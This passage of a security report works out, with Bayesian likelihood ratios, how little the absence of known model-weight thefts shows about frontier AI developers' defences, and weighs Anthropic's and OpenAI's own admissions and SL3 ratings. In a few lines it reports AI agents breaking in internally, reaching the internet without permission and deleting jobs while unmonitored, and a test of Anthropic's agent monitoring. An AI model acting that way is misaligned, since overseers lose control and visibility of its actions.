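Either value of s is defensible because the calculation assumes weak defences. Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not verify the report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. If the report is right, a success rate of 0.7 or more seems fair for a state that makes a serious attempt, though the size of the weights is a reason not to set it much higher.

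The values most favourable to the argument that the evidence seems to allow are 0.72 for t, 0.9 for s, and 0.38 for n and e together, which was the estimate for thefts spread over three years. With these values, the ratio is about 1.33, and a 30 per cent belief rises to 36 per cent, a noticeable but small change.

The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so one low factor limits how much the absence of a known theft can change our minds. If e is 0.3, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, even if a state certainly tried, succeeded and got noticed. This also limits how much better evidence about states' intentions would help. In the first case, learning for certain that a state had tried would raise the final belief only from 31 to 32 per cent.

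### How many failed operations would be enough?

The absence of a known theft would be more informative if states had made more attempts, because each success would be another chance for a theft to become public. If a state's operations succeed half the time and each theft has a 15 per cent chance of becoming public, each operation has a 7.5 per cent chance of producing a publicly known theft. The chance that 39 independent operations produce none is 0.925^39, or about 4.8 per cent, while for 38 operations it is just above 5 per cent. We would therefore need 39 serious operations, none of them exposed as a theft, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below 50 per cent.

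| Chance that a theft becomes public | Operations needed to put the success rate below 50% | Operations needed to put it below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 29 |
| 50% | 11 | 59 |
| 15% | 39 | 199 |
| 5% | 119 | 598 |

If just under 50 per cent of states' operations succeeded, a developer's security would be terrible, since 39 operations would give states about nineteen copies of the weights. Stopping nine operations in ten would fit RAND's definition of SL4. It would take 199 operations without a known theft to show, from that absence alone, that a developer had reached that standard.

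These numbers are large but possible, given RAND's estimate of how many operations the top cyber powers can mount. But outsiders don't know how many of those operations have targeted model weights. The public record contains no confirmed case of a state seriously trying to steal a frontier developer's weights and failing. The blocked phishing of OpenAI's staff was not such an attempt.

Outsiders also learn nothing from an operation that fails unnoticed, although its failure would be a success for the defences. A developer that has detected serious attempts could give outsiders much better evidence by publishing a yearly count of them. Outsiders would then at least know how many detected attempts could have led to a known theft.

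### Why silence is better evidence against criminals

Criminals who steal data often want the victim to know, because to extort money from a developer they have to tell it what they have taken. This raises n almost to 1. They also have to seem willing to publish if the developer refuses to pay, which raises e. Extortion removes one of the reasons for criminals to ignore weights, because they don't need the chips to run a model if they only threaten to release it. Some thieves and leakers publish without demanding a ransom, either for attention or because they think everyone should have the model. The files taken from NovelAI were circulating online within about a day.

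Suppose that criminals are as likely as the state in the first case to try and to succeed (0.5 and 0.7), but that n is 0.95 and e is 0.7. We set e no higher because a victim might pay to keep the theft quiet. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.30, and a 30 per cent belief that the developer can resist criminals rises to 36 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for states. The number of unexposed operations needed to put the success rate below 50 per cent changes much more, from 39 for states to eight for criminals. The values of n and e are invented, but the direction of the difference seems fairly safe.

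Criminals probably also try more often, since there are many gangs and they don't risk a diplomatic crisis. If t for criminals is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ratio rises to 1.7. But many gangs may be content with stolen API keys, which they can resell immediately.

In RAND's terms, the absence of a known theft helps to distinguish a developer at SL2, which leading criminal groups could probably rob, from one at SL3, which they probably could not. It hardly helps to distinguish SL3 from SL5, because the attackers who could rob only the SL3 developer are those most likely to keep the theft secret. A developer can therefore cite its clean record as modest evidence that it can resist extortionists, but the record is very weak evidence that it can resist China or Russia, because the ratio in that case is only about 1.06.

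A criminal who sold the weights privately to a government would have the same reasons as a state to keep the theft secret, so the higher figures apply only to criminals who profit from publicity or from threatening it.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People often use the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to dismiss arguments from silence altogether. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that the slogan is usually wrong. If seeing some sign would make a claim more probable, looking for the sign and not finding it must make the claim less probable. In the paper's example, bear tracks in the snow around a cabin would suggest that a bear had visited, so fresh snow without tracks is evidence that none did.

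A public report of stolen weights is more likely if a developer's defences are weak, so the absence of a report is evidence that they are strong. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false here too, but this shows only the direction of the evidence. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the absence of a sign can be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce the sign. If the absence of a report is only 1.06 times as likely with strong defences as with weak ones, it is very weak evidence.

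Stephens also describes a case in which the slogan holds. Suppose the visitor to the cabin has a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way. A state that steals weights covers its own tracks. If it always succeeded, n would be 0 and the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. But intruders make mistakes and defectors sometimes talk, so the ratio is slightly above 1.

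### "Nothing has happened, so it works"

The absence of a reported theft does not prove that a developer's defences work. A theft may have happened without being reported, and a developer that no state has tried to rob would have avoided theft by states even with poor security.

Stephens compares the absence of a known theft to the absence of reported side effects from a drug when nobody has looked for any. The lack of reports is no evidence that the drug is safe, because nobody would have found the harm if it existed. A developer that hasn't searched its records for signs of a theft is in the same position, and so was Anthropic before it searched for break-ins by its own agents.

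Most people assume they would have heard if weights had been stolen, and don't search for evidence. In a newspaper column, the philosopher Sandy Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut". He argues that it is fairly safe when the facts are easy to observe, when competent reporters can publish what they find, and when their reports would reach us. The last condition holds, because news of stolen frontier weights would spread widely once a newspaper had it. The first fails, because a copied file leaves nothing for a reporter to see. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* also treats some inferences from absence as reliable, and considers how well the available sources cover the subject. The close press coverage of AI companies doesn't extend to their network logs.

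Who is silent also matters. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* suggests that people stay silent when what they would like others to believe conflicts with a constraint such as the need to be accurate. A developer would surely like the public to believe that nobody has ever stolen its weights, so if it doesn't say this, its silence is slight evidence that someone has. The evidence is only slight because lawyers might advise against any such statement, and an honest company might not be sure enough to make it.

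According to *Revisiting the Argument from Silence*, the historian John Lange concluded that arguments from silence have to be judged one at a time, and that they can suggest that something is true but never prove it.

Some philosophers think that arguments from missing evidence have a purpose that probabilities don't capture. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer points out that scientists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. He thinks this is justified because it gives them a way to investigate related hypotheses. For model weights, those would include hypotheses about how long the developer keeps records of traffic leaving its model servers, and whether anyone has searched those records for a theft. Learning this might change the estimate more than the absence of a known theft does, but it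 would require other evidence.

### The four factors affect one another

Multiplying the formula's factors is correct even though they are not independent, as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of noticing, for example, should be the chance of noticing a successful theft, which may differ from the chance of noticing an average attempt.

Suppose half of a state's operations are careful, with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance that outsiders notice. The other half are clumsy, with a 50 per cent chance of success and a 90 per cent chance that outsiders notice. On average, 70 per cent succeed and outsiders notice 50 per cent, as in the first case above. But most successes come from the careful operations, so outsiders notice only about 39 per cent of the successful ones. Using 0.39 for n lowers the ratio from 1.06 to 1.04.

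Other connections probably weaken the argument too. A developer with poor records is easier to steal from and less likely to notice. A state that waits for a good opportunity tries less often, but its successful thefts are harder to notice. However, a clumsy theft may alert so many people that nobody can keep it secret, which would strengthen the argument by making e higher for the thefts that get noticed.

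The thefts may also be connected, which is a bigger problem for the count of 39 operations. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that governments and developers have a settled practice of keeping every such theft secret. Then the chance of hearing about none of them is at least 20 per cent, however many thefts there have been. The likelihood ratio could never exceed 5, and no number of operations would give 95 per cent confidence about the success rate.

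### Old silence and new models

The absence of known thefts is more informative about earlier years in one respect, because older thefts have had longer to become public. If half of all thefts become public within 24 months, a theft from December 2023 had about a 65 per cent chance of being public by December 2026, while one from June 2026 had about a 16 per cent chance. But states probably had less interest in stealing the models of 2023.

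Suppose the chance of a serious attempt was 10 per cent in 2023 and 45 per cent in 2026, and that an attempt on a weak developer would have succeeded 70 per cent of the time in both years. The likelihood ratio from the absence of a known theft is then about 1.05 for each year. The evidence is weak for 2023 because a serious attempt was unlikely, and for 2026 because news of a theft has had little time to come out.

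The absence of known thefts in earlier years is also evidence about defences and attackers that have since changed. Developers have added controls and attackers have gained AI agents, so a conclusion that was right about 2023 may not hold in 2027.

The absence of a known theft is almost no evidence that a newly trained model is secure, because no thief has had time to both copy it and be discovered.

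## What do developers and reviewers say directly, and does it agree?

Anthropic admitted in its risk report of 14 August 2026 that its defences are not good enough to stop a sophisticated state attack. In December, people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic described both companies in similar terms. These statements are much stronger evidence about the companies' security than the absence of a known theft, although most of the people making them also want something, such as government help or stricter rules.

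### Whom Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. According to rud.is, the August report describes ASL-3 as protection against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

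Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published six months earlier in February, has much the same exclusions. It leaves out state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that defending against such insiders and advanced state attackers required investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The report's scope might still include a state that infected a popular software package and happened to infect Anthropic's systems, but not a state that set out to steal Claude.

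Anthropic's models became much more valuable to a thief between February, when its best model was Claude Opus 4.6, and August, when it had Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. thezvi complains that weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3". If the standard stayed the same while the incentive to steal grew, the risk of theft probably rose.

Anthropic recommends stronger security for the AI industry than it has achieved itself. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February rewrite of the company's safety policy includes RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's plans for its own security are public goals that it can change, not firm commitments.

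### Ten controls and six missing caveats

Both risk reports list the same ten controls. The last column below is an inference, based partly on the break-ins already described.

| Control | Purpose | What might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Make copying terabytes slower and easier to notice | Taking a compressed or partial copy |
| Approval by a second employee | Stop one person from opening the weights alone | An accomplice or a deceived colleague |
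| Approved programs only | Block malware on employees' devices | Malicious code run by an approved tool |
| Hardware login keys | Defeat fake login pages | Forged passes, like those made with Microsoft's key |
| Approved devices only | Block logins from an attacker's computer | An infected company laptop |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Keep weights inside Anthropic's own storage | Another way of sending data out |
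| Hourly logins for privileged accounts | Limit the use of stolen credentials | An intruder who stays on the device |
| Separated networks | Confine an intruder to one area | A forgotten connection, as at Microsoft |
| Central monitoring | Flag unusual activity | Staff who misread the warning, as at OpenAI |
| Approved network locations only | Make credentials useless from outside | An intruder already inside the network |

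At least four of the ten make stolen credentials harder to use, which is sensible because hackers used stolen or guessed passwords in several of the break-ins at technology firms. Those four would do less against a patient intruder working from an employee's approved laptop, who would mainly have to get past the second approver, the data limits and the monitoring.

Readers can't tell how well the controls work, because Anthropic removed some of the caveats. In February it marked a redaction in one control, the second approver, and withheld an entire appendix without saying what it covered. In August it removed caveats from six of the ten controls without identifying them, as rud.is points out. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses or become more careful about publishing them. The public list probably makes the defences look better than they are, but withholding the caveats is reasonable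 because they would help an attacker.

An outside reviewer could read the full version in confidence and publish a verdict. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi.

Outsiders have tested a related system, Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. rud.is reports that a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking it in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

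An incident in the August report suggests how incomplete the monitoring was. AI agents were running unmonitored on a group of computers with "very sensitive resources", and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied something instead, Anthropic might not have noticed. The company has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of such computers.

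### Who counts as an insider?

Even Anthropic's claim to stop corporate spies is disputed. The online post that accused the company of breaking its security promise led to an argument about the term "sophisticated insiders", a group outside the standard's scope. Anthropic defines them as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

The critic argued that this definition could cover data-centre managers and executives at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, since they can reach the machines. If so, the standard excludes many people who work for Anthropic's competitors from the attackers Anthropic has promised to stop. Otherwise, the promise includes them, and the critic doubted that Anthropic could keep it.

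An Anthropic employee replied that they took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy used broader wording. They believed Anthropic was meeting its standard, including against people at partner companies who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. But they said the judgement wasn't theirs to make, and that they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

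Another reply in Anthropic's defence said that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have often defeated such protections.

The exchange didn't settle whether Anthropic had broken its promise, because the critic had not tested any data centre and the employee gave an impression instead of evidence. Neither claimed that Anthropic could stop a state. The employee's uncertainty about the wording is a reason to be careful with any summary of what Anthropic claims, especially as the February report repeats the disputed definition.

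### The level 3 ratings

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Two former White House officials spoke on the record. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, who has studied the companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "could do a lot more" and should be required to. Her remark supports stricter rules but isn't an assessment of any company's defences.

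Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. In Gupta's account, it did not dispute the rating. After its August admission, it could not credibly have claimed to resist states, but it could have objected to "just below SL3", which is slightly worse than how it had described its own defences.

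Since the reviews are unpublished, outsiders don't know who carried them out, when, or whether the reviewers tested anything or only interviewed staff. Rosen and the two unnamed people may also be relying on the same review, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. A company could also meet SL4 on some measures and only SL2 on others, which a single rating wouldn't show.

The rating is still plausible, because Anthropic's own documents suggest roughly the same level. SL3 should include protection against insiders with real access, but Anthropic claims to stop only "unsophisticated insiders", so its security may fall short of SL3 on this point.

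Rosen also said the companies had not gone further because stronger security would slow them down and make them less competitive, according to *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. They would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. She now heads research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wants the government to share expertise and classified threat assessments with developers. Wanting that help gives her a reason to stress the danger, though she may want it because she has seen how weak the defences are.

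The rating may also be out of date. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic now trained sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make their weights harder to steal. This is one of the measures Rosen called for, and it protects unreleased models, the ones a state would most want. Anthropic was also replacing outside software components with its own, which should reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks.

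Amodei added that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many remain. It suggests that the company was working hard on security, but also that it had a lot to fix.

### What the other developers claim

OpenAI's known security measures are not a claim about which attackers it can stop. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report, describes how OpenAI tightened security after DeepSeek released a rival model that January. OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers without internet access, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked internet connections by default to protect its weights. It also limited who could learn about new algorithms. Staff working on its o1 model had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing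 it in shared offices.

These details came from unnamed people at OpenAI and made the company look careful, so they deserve less trust than an admission of weakness would. They also predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission and outside researchers got into its code repository. Those incidents show that OpenAI had not applied equally strict controls everywhere, though they don't show that the measures protecting the weights had failed.

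In August 2025, xAI claimed in its risk management framework that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That is close to the scope of ASL-3 and doesn't cover states. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities, but these recommendations don't show that the company has reached those levels. Meta's February 2025 framework promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically and commercially practical. None of the three companies claims it can stop the most capable states.

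### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic warned in the filing that states, state-sponsored hackers and insiders could get at its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that people might apply for jobs under false identities to reach secret information, and that outsiders might pressure employees to share it. A foreign intelligence service might use either method.

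Risk warnings in investor filings are weak evidence because companies list almost anything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls these documents "mostly repetitious boilerplate". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that Anthropic listed 93 pages of risks, against 38 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. The longer list doesn't mean that Anthropic is easier to steal from.

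NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* mentions one attack by a state-linked group from Anthropic's S-1 filing. The group misused Claude Code in 2025 but did not break into Anthropic. Neither NDTV Profit nor CBS News reports that the filing disclosed any theft of model weights.

This omission is more informative than a company's ordinary silence, because a company could be sued for misleading investors if it says theft "could" happen when it knows a serious theft has already happened. The omission is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic knew of no major theft in October, but it is no evidence about thefts Anthropic had missed. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so the US securities rule on reporting material incidents should now apply to it.

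### How much is an admission worth?

Companies rarely benefit from admitting that they are vulnerable, so an admission is usually stronger evidence than a boast. Suppose a developer that couldn't stop a top state would admit it 50 per cent of the time, while a developer that could stop one would falsely say it couldn't 2 per cent of the time. An admission would then be 25 times as likely from a developer that couldn't stop a top state as from one that could. If we started with a 30 per cent probability that the developer could stop one, as in the calculation about the absence of a known theft, an admission would lower it to about 2 per cent.

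The admission did Anthropic less harm than this assumes. The company wants to cooperate more with governments on security, and by saying that no other developer does better, it makes the weakness look less like its own fault. If these motives raise the chance of a false admission from 2 to 10 per cent, the ratio falls to 5 and the estimate rises to about 8 per cent. All these percentages are invented, but even with an estimate of 8 per cent, the admission changes the result far more than the absence of a known theft, which raised it only from 30 to 31 per cent.

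The claim that Anthropic can stop criminals deserves less weight. If 95 per cent of developers that could stop them would say so, and 60 per cent of those that couldn't would say the same, a developer that could would be about 1.6 times as likely to make the claim as one that couldn't. The claim would then raise a 50 per cent belief that Anthropic can stop criminals to only about 61 per cent.

Anthropic is also a much better source on itself than on its competitors. For example, it can't inspect Google's defences, which Dean thought might be one level higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic's claim that no frontier developer can stop a top state is therefore an informed guess, though it's probably right, since RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

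### Where the direct statements agree, and what they add

The direct statements mostly agree with what outsiders could infer. The break-ins suggest that a state could probably get into a developer's network, and neither Anthropic nor the people who described the reviews claim that a top state would then fail to steal the weights. No one is known to have used stolen weights for extortion, which is modest evidence that developers can resist criminals, and the ratings near SL3 are consistent with that.

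The statements also include facts that outsiders could not have learned from a list of blocked attacks or prosecutions. Anthropic excludes insiders with access to its model systems from its standard, and it left this exclusion in place as its models improved. Rosen's account also suggests that the weakness is partly a choice, since developers could have better security if they accepted slower progress.

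TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, comes closest to showing whether a state has already stolen anything, which the statements about defences don't reveal. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year investigating American AI data centres and concluded that all of them were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Officials and data-centre operators told the pair about one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre.

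TIME does not name the company or the thieves. "Intellectual property" could mean weights, but it could also mean software or the design of the building. Neither the victim nor a government has confirmed the case, so it doesn't count as a publicly known theft of weights, though it may be one that only a few people have heard about.
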